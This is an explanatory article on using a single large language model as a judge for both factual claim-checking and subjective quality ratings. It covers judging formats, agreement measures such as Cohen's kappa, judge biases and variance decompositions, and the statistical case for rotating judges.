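# Using one strong language model to judge both factual accuracy and subjective quality

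## What an LLM judge is and why an evaluation might use only one

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that scores, labels or ranks the output of an AI system, called the candidate. Researchers use judges because AI systems now produce so much open-ended text. A short program can mark a multiple-choice test but can't assess whether a twelve-page report is accurate or easy to follow, and people who can are slow and expensive. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 3,334 papers on text generation from four computational linguistics conferences. Before 2023, fewer than 1 percent used an LLM judge. In 2025, 46 percent did, while 43 percent used human evaluators.

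Judges do two different kinds of work. In factual scoring, the judge decides whether something is correct or supported by a source, and the answer doesn't depend on taste. In subjective scoring, it rates qualities such as clarity or helpfulness, on which competent people can reasonably disagree. Many evaluations use the same strong model for both.

### What the judge receives and returns

A judge is usually an ordinary model plus a prompt, which is a text containing the instructions and the material to assess. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, has one of the simplest judges. Its prompt contains a question, a reference answer (one known to be correct) and the candidate's answer. The instructions are to consider correctness, completeness and relevance, and to reply with only yes or no. A program then counts the yeses.

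Most judging prompts follow one of three formats. In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers, then picks the better one or declares a tie. Suppose the question is whether heat pumps are noisy. Answer A gives a figure in decibels and compares it to a refrigerator's, while answer B only says that modern units are quiet. The judge returns "A". *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for later work. Its pairwise prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors, and requires a short explanation before the verdict.

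Pairwise comparison has two practical drawbacks. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of candidates, so six candidates make 15 pairs and eighteen make 153. The order of the answers can also sway the verdict, which is called position bias. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan. It preferred whichever answer came first, and both times it explained that this answer was more detailed. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only when the two verdicts match.

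Direct rating avoids both problems by showing the judge one answer at a time and asking for a score on a stated scale. The decibel answer might get 8 out of 10 and the vaguer one 5. However, Zheng and colleagues point out that a judge working this way may miss a small difference between two close answers, and that its absolute scores are likely to change more than pairwise verdicts would if the judge model changes.

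A rubric is a written list of criteria that the judge applies to an output, often answering yes or no for each. For the heat pump question, the list might read "gives a noise level with a unit" and "says how far from the unit the figure applies". The decibel answer meets only the first, so it scores one out of two. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compare the three formats and credit rubrics with more detailed and interpretable results. The judge sees only one answer, so it can't be swayed by the order of answers, and it has no numerical scale to calibrate. Rubric criteria can still be subjective. HealthBench, a medical test with 48,562 yes-or-no criteria, covers the tone of the reply as well as its accuracy.

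Evaluators can add a reference answer to any of these formats, which can greatly affect factual scoring. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers to ten math questions, each in both orders, for a total of 20 judgments. With the default prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of them. When the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem separately first and added its solution to the prompt, the number fell to 3. GPT-4 had misgraded some problems even though it could solve them, but this was a small test of a 2023 model.

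### A pipeline with three scoring stages

Research agents are AI systems that search the web and write up what they find. In a hypothetical evaluation, a user asks one for a report comparing heat pumps with gas boilers in houses built before 1940. The user gives four instructions: cover running costs, cover noise, include a table of prices, and write for an owner with no technical training. The agent returns a twelve-page report. One model then judges the report in three stages, each with its own question.

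The pipeline splits the report into 50 claims, 40 of which cite a source. The judge receives each cited claim with the text of its source and returns "supported", "contradicted" or "insufficient evidence". If it returns "supported" for 34, the report scores 85 percent (34/40) on its cited claims and 68 percent (34/50) on all its claims.

*Checking instructions.* The judge receives the user's request and the report, and returns "met" or "not met" for each of the four instructions.

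To rate quality, the judge reads the request and the whole report, then gives separate scores for clarity and usefulness, each from 1 to 5. Each point on the scale has a written description.

The judge scores factual accuracy in the claim stage and subjective quality in the rating stage. The instruction stage involves some of both, because the table of prices is either there or not, but people could disagree about whether the prose suits an owner with no technical training.

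Published evaluations look much like this. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores research reports on coverage of required content, on claims against sources (with the same two ratios as above) and on presentation. A single model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, extracts the claims and does all the judging. *Thomson* (2026) also describes using LLMs to judge rubric items, cited claims and whole reports, with the whole reports scored from 0 to 5. In the claim stage, candidates often cited a source only the first time they stated a fact, so later mentions looked unsupported. *Thomson* therefore adds a step in which a judge checks whether an already verified claim entails the uncited one.

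### MT-Bench and the 2023 result

Zheng and colleagues made the first systematic study of LLM judges, which other researchers had already tried. Their test, MT-Bench, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories that range from writing and roleplay to math and coding. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, judged the same kind of pairs.

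GPT-4 agreed with human voters about as often as they agreed with each other, and this is still the result that papers cite when they use an LLM judge. On the first question of each conversation, leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85 percent of the time, and two human voters agreed 81 percent of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66 and 63 percent. Random voting would give 50 percent without ties and 33 percent with them. When voters who had disagreed with GPT-4 saw its explanation, they found it reasonable in 75 percent of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34 percent.

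The 85 percent figure excludes ties, which removes 484 of the 1,343 votes behind the comparison. The study counted a case as a tie whenever GPT-4 reversed its verdict after the answers were swapped, so the figure leaves out the judge's order-dependent verdicts. Agreement ranged from about 70 percent for closely matched models to nearly 100 percent for very unequal ones. Most importantly for a pipeline like the one above, people voted on overall preference, which Zheng and colleagues note combines accuracy, relevance and creativity in a single measure. Their result is good evidence that a strong model can predict which answer people will like, but much weaker evidence that it can check facts and rate style equally well.

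### The case for a single judge

The main argument for using only one judge is that it applies one standard. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models grade answers to 600 hard exam questions as right or wrong, with the correct answer in the prompt. Average accuracy was 96.5 percent. This is probably slightly too high, because where at least 90 percent of the judge setups agreed, the researchers took the majority verdict as the truth. On the 124 questions where the setups nearly all agreed, GPT-5.5 erred only by rejecting good answers, and Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting bad ones. The choice of model was also the main influence on whether subjective ratings of sentiment and toxicity came out too high or too low.

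If one team grades its research agent with GPT-5.5 and another uses Gemini 3.7 Flash, part of any gap between the agents' scores will come from the graders. A shared judge at least applies the same threshold to both agents.

The argument also applies across stages, though less strongly. Suppose one model checks instructions and another rates clarity. The instruction judge accepts "seasonal coefficient of performance" as plain enough for a lay owner, but the clarity judge deducts a point for jargon. The two scores then conflict only because the judges differ. A single judge makes such conflicts less likely, but it does not put "85 percent of claims supported" and "4 out of 5 for clarity" on a common scale.

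Using one judge also means less tuning. Judges have quirks that evaluators find by trial and error. Chen and colleagues used some negative criteria, which describe bad content and lower the score of a report that contains it. Their judge sometimes marked such a criterion as fulfilled when the report had avoided the bad content, so they added a reminder to the prompt. Another model might need a different reminder or none. Three stages with one judge make three combinations of prompt and model to test, while three stages with three judges each make nine. Testing them matters because a prompt's wording affects which errors judges make. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that 81 percent of the judges' errors were wrongly accepted answers with a minimal prompt, against 52 percent with a long and detailed one.

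Using one judge also makes replication easier. Chen and colleagues name the exact dated version of their judge and set its temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to 0. Anyone who wants to repeat the scoring needs access to only that model. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) point out in *Reliability without Validity* that companies update the models they host, sometimes without announcing it. If an evaluation relies on models from five companies, an update by any one of them can break it.

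The cost of judging is easy to underestimate because a judge may read the same report many times. One of the three question sets that Chen and colleagues use has about 26 criteria per question, and the judge assesses each criterion separately. For a report of 10,000 tokens (the word fragments by which companies bill), that makes about 260,000 tokens of input before any claim checking. At the April 2026 list prices that Norman and colleagues collected, this input costs $1.30 per report with Claude Opus 4.6 and about 4 cents with GPT-4o-mini. For a thousand reports, Claude Opus 4.6 costs $1,300, and three judges at that price cost $3,900.

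Using a single judge assumes that one model is good enough for every stage. Strong language models can attempt to compare a claim with a long web page, apply a list of detailed criteria and rate the clarity of prose, all from written instructions alone. Chen and colleagues chose their judge because it follows instructions well, handles long inputs and balances accuracy and cost reasonably.

Some recent results suggest that the choice of judge often does not decide which candidate wins, although the possibility that it might is an obvious objection to using only one. *LexRubric* (2026), a test of open-ended legal tasks, ranked 18 models with one judge and then repeated the ranking with three others, and the order stayed highly consistent. In *Right Answers, Wrong States* (2026), a study of teams of AI agents, three judges from different developers put seven experimental settings in the same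 order, although their absolute scores differed. If a second judge nearly always reproduces the first one's ranking, it adds cost but little information. These checks are encouraging but limited, because candidates that are far apart are easy to rank, as the MT-Bench figures show, and judges that share a bias will also agree with each other.

A single judge's mistakes, however, can affect every score. Suppose the judge in the heat pump pipeline tends to take confident, polished prose as a sign of accuracy. A well-written report then scores higher in the claim stage, because the judge passes a few unsupported claims, and again in the rating stage. Both good scores come partly from the same error, though they seem to confirm each other. Repeating the evaluation with the same judge reproduces the error, and applying a common standard doesn't help if that standard is wrong. The judge may also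 apply different thresholds to different candidates, since judges tend to favor their own outputs, as Pombal and colleagues found even with criteria that a program could verify. Only a comparison with human judgments can show how serious these problems are in a given evaluation, and Yang and colleagues found such a comparison in just 16 percent of the 2025 papers.

### Measures of agreement

Researchers use several measures to describe how good a judge is, and a judge can do well on one and badly on another.

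Exact agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It is easy to understand but depends heavily on how ties are counted. In *MindTailor* (2026), a study of AI systems for emotional support, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed on 66 percent of comparisons when a tie counted as a label, and on 82 percent of those that neither judge called a tie. The study compares these figures with the 63 and 81 percent for human voters on MT-Bench, but this is a rough comparison because those voters were judging answers to quite different questions.

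Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, and rank correlation uses only the order of the scores. If a person rates three reports 2, 3 and 4, and the judge rates them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1 but the exact agreement is zero. The three judges in *Right Answers, Wrong States* similarly reached a correlation of 1.00, with identical rankings on different scales. Correlation therefore works well for leaderboards but poorly for deciding whether a report has passed a fixed mark.

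Test–retest reliability is how consistently a judge scores the same items across repeated runs. Norman and colleagues measured it by running each item three to five times with caching turned off, so that each run generated a new response.

They measured position bias by presenting each pair of answers in both orders, calculating how often the answer in the first position won, and taking the difference between that rate and one half. A judge that picks the first position 60 times out of 100 has a position bias of 0.10. Position bias among their 21 judges ranged from 0.002 to 0.192. Zheng and colleagues had used a harder test, with two very similar answers from the same model, and found that GPT-4's verdicts were consistent in only 65 percent of cases when the order was swapped. A judge can have high test–retest reliability and still be biased. One that always picks the first answer gives the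 same verdict every time it sees the same pair in the same order, but its position bias is 0.5, the maximum possible.

Cohen's kappa corrects exact agreement for chance. The formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o stands for the share of items on which the two raters actually agree, and p_e for the share on which they would agree by luck alone, given how often each of them uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

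Suppose a person and the judge both label 100 claims from the claim-checking stage, with "contradicted" and "insufficient evidence" merged into "not supported":

| | Person: supported | Person: not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: supported | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Judge: not supported | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

They agree on 82 + 6 = 88 claims, so p_o = 0.88, but much of this agreement could occur by chance. The judge labels 90 percent of the claims "supported" and the person labels 86 percent "supported". By chance alone, both would choose "supported" for 0.90 × 0.86 = 0.774 of the claims and "not supported" for 0.10 × 0.14 = 0.014, which gives p_e = 0.788. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.788) / (1 − 0.788), or about 0.43.

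The table shows why the lower number is fairer. This stage is meant to catch unsupported claims, and the judge caught 6 of 14. A judge that labeled every claim as supported would agree with the person 86 percent of the time and have a kappa of 0. If both raters had instead used the two labels equally often, the same 88 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76.

Published figures show gaps nearly as wide. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found exact agreement with people between 79 and 85 percent for their 21 judges, and kappas between 0.38 and 0.51. They attribute the whole gap to correcting for chance and write that 85 percent agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Correcting for chance can't explain the whole gap, because with three labels and the chance level they give, one third, 85 percent agreement would produce a kappa of about 0.78. Their exact agreement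 probably leaves out ties, while their kappa includes them. A kappa of 0.48 at that chance level means agreement of about 65 percent, close to the 66 percent that GPT-4 reached in 2023 with ties included.

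## Statistical theory: what keeping the judge fixed cancels

One argument for using a single judge is that it applies one standard. If the judge is too harsh by the same amount for every candidate, subtracting one candidate's score from another's removes that error. Subtraction doesn't remove errors that differ between candidates.

### A score in four parts

The score that judge j gives candidate c can be written as

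X_cj = q_c + b_j + g_cj + e_cj

Here q_c is the candidate's quality. The judge offset, b_j, is the amount by which this judge scores higher or lower than a reference group of judges. The judge–candidate interaction, g_cj, is any further amount by which the judge scores this particular candidate higher or lower. Noise, e_cj, varies from one run or test question to the next.

When the same judge scores candidates A and B, the difference is

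X_Aj − X_Bj = (q_A − q_B) + (g_Aj − g_Bj) + (e_Aj − e_Bj)

The offset b_j cancels in the difference between two scores from the same judge. Suppose two research agents write heat pump reports that deserve 4.0 and 3.6 for clarity. A judge that is half a point too harsh gives them 3.5 and 3.1, and the gap is still 0.4. If the judge also takes half a point off the first agent's report for its bulleted lists, which the reference group doesn't mind, the scores become 3.0 and 3.1, and the less clear report ranks higher.

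The noise doesn't cancel either, although averaging over many questions reduces it. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) relies on paired tests to cancel leftover judge noise, but pairing cancels only what the two scores share.

These formulas come from generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement that divides the variation in scores by source. It separates relative error, which affects comparisons, from absolute error, which affects decisions against a fixed mark. *A taxonomy of reliability indices for cluster‐level constructs* gives the example of comparing two schools or comparing one school with a threshold. A judge offset is harmless when comparing the two schools but can be very harmful when comparing one with the threshold.

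*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured how large a judge's average offset can be. Twelve models graded 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human reference to 189 below it, yet their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. At a pass mark of 600, 56 percent of all essays passed on the human score but failed with Amazon's Nova Lite. Correcting the average offset with 100 human-scored essays cut this to 10 percent, but another 16 percent then passed despite failing on the human score.

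The cancellation also requires using the same version of the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. If a team grades its old agent with one version and its new agent with the next, the difference between the agents' scores includes the whole shift between the judges.

### When one offset is enough

In some evaluations, judges differ mainly by a constant. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, rates how faithful answers are to their sources. Mistral-Large-3 gave an average score of 0.898 and GPT-4o Mini 0.823, and the gap persisted across samples. In *FinReasoning* (2026), two judges gave 19 models different absolute scores for financial analysis but ranked them in much the same order. *GIM* (2026) corrects each of five judges by a single number. After that correction, any one judge can place a model within three ranks of its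 position on the scale built from all five.

*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) uses the cancellation argument. It compares flat and hierarchical teams of AI agents on 43 products, using five judges. The judges agreed poorly on absolute scores, so the researchers subtracted each judge's score for one team from its score for the other and correlated these differences across judges. The judges were consistent about the direction of the effect. This is the right check because an interaction would make the judges disagree about the differences.

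The result for Sunkavalli's essays is less favorable. Differences in judges' average severity accounted for 16.7 percent of the variation in scores, and differences in how judges treated particular essays accounted for 14.3 percent. Keeping the judge fixed cancels only the first part. These figures are for single essays, and some of the second part would average out for a candidate that wrote many.

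### What subtraction leaves behind

An interaction can arise without favoritism, because a judge's offset may depend on how good the answer is. On two of four sets of English essays, Sunkavalli found that judges were harsher toward strong essays than toward weak ones, relative to trained human raters. This shrinks the gap between a good candidate and a bad one but usually preserves their order.

It can do more damage when the result is the size of a gap. *CoMPASS* (2026) tests whether chatbots encourage users to form one-sided emotional attachments, by comparing scores in treatment and control conversations. Two judges each scored both sides of every comparison. One of them rarely gave a 0, which raised the scores of control conversations that the other had marked at the bottom of the scale. The judges ranked the chatbots almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But in one group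 of 24 planned tests, 22 were statistically significant with the first judge and only 12 with the second, and the measured effects for both Claude models became negative.

Factual scoring has its own version of the problem. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) models a pass-or-fail judge that grades successive versions of an AI agent. On average,

reported success rate = FPR + J × true success rate

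where FPR is the false-positive rate, the share of failures that the judge passes, and J is the share of real successes that it passes minus FPR. Suppose the judge passes 90 percent of successes and 10 percent of failures, so that J is 0.8. Two versions with true success rates of 50 and 60 percent then appear to score 50 and 58 percent. The constant has dropped out of the difference, but the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 8.

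Now suppose both versions really succeed 60 percent of the time, but the new one's failures are more convincing and the judge passes 20 percent of them. The old version scores 58 percent and the new one 62 percent. The judge grades 90 percent of the old version's work correctly and 86 percent of the new version's, yet its scores show an improvement when there was none. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that a biased judge can disturb a ranking even when its accuracy is high.

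Sometimes candidate-specific errors happen to be equal. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) compared judges' estimates of two models' accuracy with the true figures. On engineering questions, Gemma 4 31B estimated the difference between the models well only because its errors on the two largely canceled. Mistral Large substantially exaggerated the difference. The paper calls this cancellation luck, and an evaluator could not tell from the judge's scores alone whether it had occurred.

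### Why more questions don't help

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, worked out how much each source of error contributes to a candidate's average score. Suppose the candidate faces n scenarios (test questions or simulated conversations) and produces m answers to each, and K judges from a panel of K_tot score every answer. The variance of the average score is

Var(X̄) = σ_α²/n + σ_β²/(nm) + σ_ε²/(nmK) + (σ_γ²/K) × (K_tot − K)/(K_tot − 1)

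The symbol σ_α² stands for the variation between scenarios, since some are harder for a candidate than others, and σ_β² stands for the variation between a candidate's answers to the same scenario. The residual, σ_ε², includes the judges' random noise and any tendency to be harsher on particular scenarios or answers.

In the last term, the judge term, σ_γ² is the spread of the judges' offsets around the panel average. The fraction beside it equals 1 for a single judge. It falls to 0 when the whole panel scores everything, because offsets from an average sum to zero. This is the only term that doesn't contain n, the number of scenarios.

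Five models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B) answered two benchmarks and judged all the answers, including their own. For GPT-5.2 on MT-Bench, with 80 questions, one answer to each and one judge, the four variance terms are 0.008, 0.001, 0.007 and 0.339, and the last comes from the choice of judge. Using 800 questions would cut the sum of the first three from 0.016 to 0.0016 and leave the judge term unchanged. On the ten-point scale, the typical error from everything except the judge would fall from 0.13 to 0.04 points, while the error from the choice of judge would stay at 0.58. The judge term made up more than 94 percent of the variance for all five candidates.

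That percentage exaggerates the danger to a ranking. Zhu and colleagues estimate the offsets separately for each candidate, so their γ combines b and g from the four-part score, and a fixed judge removes b from every comparison. Their MT-Bench scores make it possible to pull the two apart:

| Candidate | Qwen as judge | Llama as judge | GPT as judge | Gemini as judge | Claude as judge | Panel average |
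|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 | 8.75 |
| GPT | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 | 8.72 |
| Claude | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 | 8.61 |
| Llama | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 | 7.86 |
| Qwen | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 | 7.13 |

About three fifths of the judge variance in this table is an offset common to all five candidates, which subtraction removes. The other two fifths is interaction, which is large enough to change the winner. The GPT judge puts GPT above Gemini, 8.67 to 8.20, while the Gemini judge puts Gemini above GPT, 9.88 to 9.71. The Gemini judge is far more lenient overall, but that doesn't affect the ranking. GPT leads under the GPT judge because that judge scores GPT only 0.05 below the panel average but Gemini 0.55 below it. If it had taken the same amount off both, Gemini would have kept its 0.03-point lead in the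 panel average.

Both judges favor their own model here, but self-preference is only one source of interaction. The Qwen judge also scores all five candidates within a much narrower range (7.87 to 8.02) than the GPT judge does (6.09 to 8.67).

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, turns the same algebra into a limit on what one judge can achieve. Reliability here means the share of the variation in candidates' measured scores that reflects stable differences between them. With one judge and an unlimited number of questions, it approaches

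σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_sj²)

where σ_s² is the variance between candidates and σ_sj² is the variance of the judge–candidate interaction. The judge offset is absent, as the cancellation argument predicts, but the interaction sets a ceiling. Anand estimated it from about 350,000 ratings of answers on a scale from 0 to 5. With six current models as the possible judges, the ceiling was 0.798 for MT-Bench questions and between 0.83 and 0.93 for three other sets. Adding an old judge, a deliberately weak one and a duplicate lowered the MT-Bench figure to 0.60. Researchers conventionally ask for at least 0.8. Given enough questions, a single current judge can meet that standard on the three other sets, but on MT-Bench it falls just short however many questions it scores.

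However, one judge may not reliably detect small improvements. In the analysis with all nine judges, two candidates had to differ by 0.54 points on the five-point scale before one judge could reliably tell them apart on MT-Bench's 80 questions. Anand found 17 published improvements on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17 points on that scale, and all were below this threshold. Error bars calculated by resampling the questions don't reveal the problem, because they ignore the error that comes from the judge. In Anand's data, they were too narrow by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8.

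The interaction nearly vanished when Anand switched from direct rating to pairwise comparison. In a smaller experiment with four judges and 11 systems, the ceiling rose to 0.986. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. This advantage varied between systems, so keeping the answers in a fixed order would have added a new candidate-specific error.

Pairwise comparison doesn't remove style bias, because a judge's preference for a style can produce the same verdicts as a difference in quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows why. Suppose a judge responds to θ + cx, where θ is an answer's quality, x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, and c is the judge's preference for elaboration. If every elaborate answer were better by some amount and c were smaller by the same amount, the judge would return the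 same verdicts, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two cases.

Xu and colleagues tested this on sets of 30 answers assembled from true and false statements, with exactly five fully correct answers in each set. About half the answers had extra wording that sounded authoritative but added no content. Ranking answers by their wins with Llama 3.1 8B as judge recovered only half of the five correct ones, and more comparisons didn't help. Presenting the same content in both a terse and an elaborate version made the bias measurable. It was strong in cheap judges and absent in the most capable ones, which is an advantage of using a strong judge.

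A team with only one judge can't discover the judge's errors from the scores alone. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) demonstrates this with Claude Haiku 4.5, which marked short science answers against checklists and got 4.7 percent of its verdicts wrong. A standard measure of internal consistency was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for a set with no errors. To learn anything about the judge, the team needs correct labels or some variation in the judge or its instructions.

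### Rotating the judges

Zhu and colleagues propose cancelling the judge term by shuffling the questions and assigning them to the judges in turn. With 80 questions and five judges, each judge scores 16 of a candidate's answers, so the total is 80 calls, the same as with a single judge. Each judge's average offset then has a weight of one fifth, and because the five offsets sum to zero, they cancel.

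With B judge calls per scenario, and leaving out the variation between scenarios, three ways of using the panel give these variances:

- Rotation: (σ_β² + σ_ε²) / (nB)
- A randomly chosen judge for each answer: (σ_β² + σ_γ² + σ_ε²) / (nB)
- All judges on every answer: (K_tot σ_β² + σ_ε²) / (nB)

Random assignment leaves some of the judge offset in the score because, by chance, some judges score more answers than others. Having all five judges score every answer cancels the offsets but covers only a fifth as many answers with the same number of calls. Rotation cancels the offsets without reducing the number of answers covered.

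Because this model gives each candidate its own set of offsets, rotating judges also cancels the average interaction, measured against the panel. This is the advantage of rotation over a fixed judge, which already removes the shared offset from comparisons. However, a judge's unusual harshness on one kind of question stays in the residual and only averages out as noise. Rotation may also cost more if some of the judges are expensive, and a team that rotates five models must tune for five sets of quirks.

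To test the method, the researchers collected every judge's score for ten answers to each MT-Bench question. They then drew 5,000 random subsamples with five judge calls per question and compared each resulting ranking with the full panel's. The top model differed from the panel's in 51 percent of subsamples with a single judge picked at random each time, 33 percent with random assignment, 27 percent when all five judges scored each answer, and 20 percent with rotation. At 50 calls per question, the rate fell to 0.2 percent with rotation but stayed at about 50 percent with a single judge.

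The 51 percent figure makes a single judge look worse than it often is. Gemini and GPT were only 0.03 points apart on the panel average, so naming the wrong one is a minor mistake. The random draw also included some poor judges. With all the data, the Qwen judge's ranking had a correlation of only 0.3 with the panel's, compared with 0.9 for the GPT and Claude judges, and the Gemini judge's ranking matched the panel's exactly. Someone who picked a strong model would have done better than the average single judge, though five candidates are too few for a precise estimate.

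Rankings were much steadier on MindEval, which rates 50 simulated mental health support sessions for qualities such as empathy and clinical appropriateness. A single judge named a different top model in 20 percent of repetitions, and the three methods that use the whole panel never did. Four of the five judges put the candidates in the same order. Zhu and colleagues suggest that detailed, domain-specific criteria leave judges less room to favor a style. Claude's lead was also much bigger, with an average of 4.43 out of 5 against 3.93 for GPT in second place. The size of that lead can't fully explain the steadier rankings, because all five judges, including Gemini, put GPT ahead of Gemini even though GPT led by just 0.08.

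Gemini was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench but one of the harshest on MindEval. Using the same model for two scoring stages therefore doesn't guarantee the same offset in both, so a correction worked out for one stage may be wrong for the other.

Rotation reproduces the panel's average opinion, which can be wrong. If all five judges overrate confident prose, their offsets from the panel average won't reveal that shared bias.

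### The error of a combined score

Many evaluations add a factual score and a subjective score into one total. For the heat pump report, the total T might combine a factual score F from the claim stage with a subjective score S from the rating stage, after putting both on the same scale:

T = w_F F + w_S S

The weights w_F and w_S set how much each score counts. If the errors in the two scores have standard deviations σ_F and σ_S and a correlation of ρ, the error variance of the total is

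Var(error in T) = w_F² σ_F² + w_S² σ_S² + 2 w_F w_S ρ σ_F σ_S

The last term is the one that a single judge can make worse. Karatoprak Ersen, Lee and Yarbrough (2026), in *Reliability of Difference Scores Obtained From Nested Data*, use the same formula for students' progress between two tests, where the term is negative because one score is subtracted from the other. They point out that classical test theory typically assumes the two errors are uncorrelated. An evaluator who averages two scores from one judge and treats them as independent evidence makes the same assumption.

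Suppose, for illustration, that both weights are one half and both error variances are 1. The error variance of the total is then 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.5ρ. If the errors are independent, it is 0.5, half that of either score alone. If their correlation is 0.6, it is 0.8, and most of the benefit of using two scores is lost. If their correlation is 1, it is 1, so adding the second score doesn't reduce the error variance.

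A correlation of 0.6 is probably high for most judges. In Sunkavalli's study, after adjusting for an essay's overall quality, the scores one judge gave it for different writing skills had an average correlation of 0.26, with individual judges ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. In the formula, a correlation of 0.26 gives an error variance of 0.63. Asking for each score in a separate call roughly halved the correlation for the cheaper judges. None of these scores came from checking a claim against a source, so they are only a rough guide to a total that includes factual accuracy.

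When two agents are compared on their totals, any offset that the judge applies equally to both cancels in each stage. The interaction between judge and agent can still accumulate across stages. With equal weights, an undeserved half point for polished prose adds a quarter of a point to an agent's total if it affects only the clarity score, and half a point if it also affects the factual score. Using the same judge for both agents does not remove this error. Using a different judge for one stage would help only if that judge rewarded polish less.

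## Direct comparisons: the same judges on factual and subjective scoring

Using one judge for a whole pipeline makes sense only if it is good at both checking facts and rating quality. Three studies from 2026 tested this by giving the same judges both kinds of tasks.

Results from different tasks are hard to compare directly. Suppose a judge marks 96 percent of exam answers correctly, and its clarity ratings correlate at 0.4 with a person's. This doesn't show that the judge is worse at clarity, because two people rating clarity might also reach only 0.4. A fair comparison has to account for how well people agree with each other on each task.

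### The same answers on three criteria

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, made such a comparison with answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. They used human ratings that Watts, Gumma and colleagues had collected for *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of 30 models with 90,000 human evaluations. Mukherjee and colleagues kept the 1,182 answers that three people had rated in full. Five judges (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B) then scored each answer on the same three criteria:

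- Task quality, from 0 to 2: does the answer meet the constraints of the task? The researchers class this as the only objective criterion, because it has a verifiable answer.
- Linguistic acceptability, from 0 to 2: would a native speaker find the answer grammatical and natural?
- Hallucinations, yes or no: does the answer contain unsupported content?

The table shows average correlations between pairs of raters. The last column divides the judge–person figure by the person–person figure.

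| Criterion | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person | Share of human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 | 66% |

Agreement was 85 to 92 percent of the human level on task quality and 49 to 66 percent on the other two criteria. This difference appeared in all three subject areas (health, finance and everyday life). The judges, the answers and the people were the same each time, so the difference must come from the criteria or their scales.

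On linguistic acceptability, the judges agreed with each other as much as people agreed with one another, but they agreed with people much less. A team that looked only at agreement between judges would have missed this.

The 88 percent figure is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. First, a judge can score above 100 percent of the human level. Everyone's ratings include personal quirks, which lower the agreement between any two people. If these quirks are independent, a judge that exactly matched the view people share would correlate at √0.474, or 0.69, with one person's ratings, which is 145 percent of the human level.

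Second, correlation ignores differences in how harshly raters score and how much of the scale they use. The judges' scores for task quality varied only about 69 percent as much as a person's. Mukherjee and colleagues also calculated a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. On this measure, the judges reached 73 percent of the human level for task quality, 52 percent for linguistic acceptability and 56 percent for hallucinations. They still come closest to human agreement on task quality, but they fall further short on all three than they did when measured by correlation.

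### Why the judge and the person need the same target

Mukherjee and colleagues also express agreement as an angle. A judge's 1,182 scores on one criterion, minus their average, can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each answer. A person's scores make another arrow, and the angle between the two is

θ = arccos |r|

where r is the correlation. The angle is 0° if the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, 60° if the correlation is 0.5, and 90° if there is no correlation.

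To compare judges with people, the researchers set one person aside and average the other two people's scores. They measure the angle between this average and each judge's scores, and between this average and the scores of the person set aside. They repeat this, setting aside each person in turn.

On task quality, the judges averaged 60.7° and the people 56.4°, though the best judge, at 55.3°, was slightly closer than the average person. On linguistic acceptability, the averages were 75.4° for judges and 64.4° for people, and on hallucinations they were 73.1° and 63.8°. No judge came as close as the average person on either.

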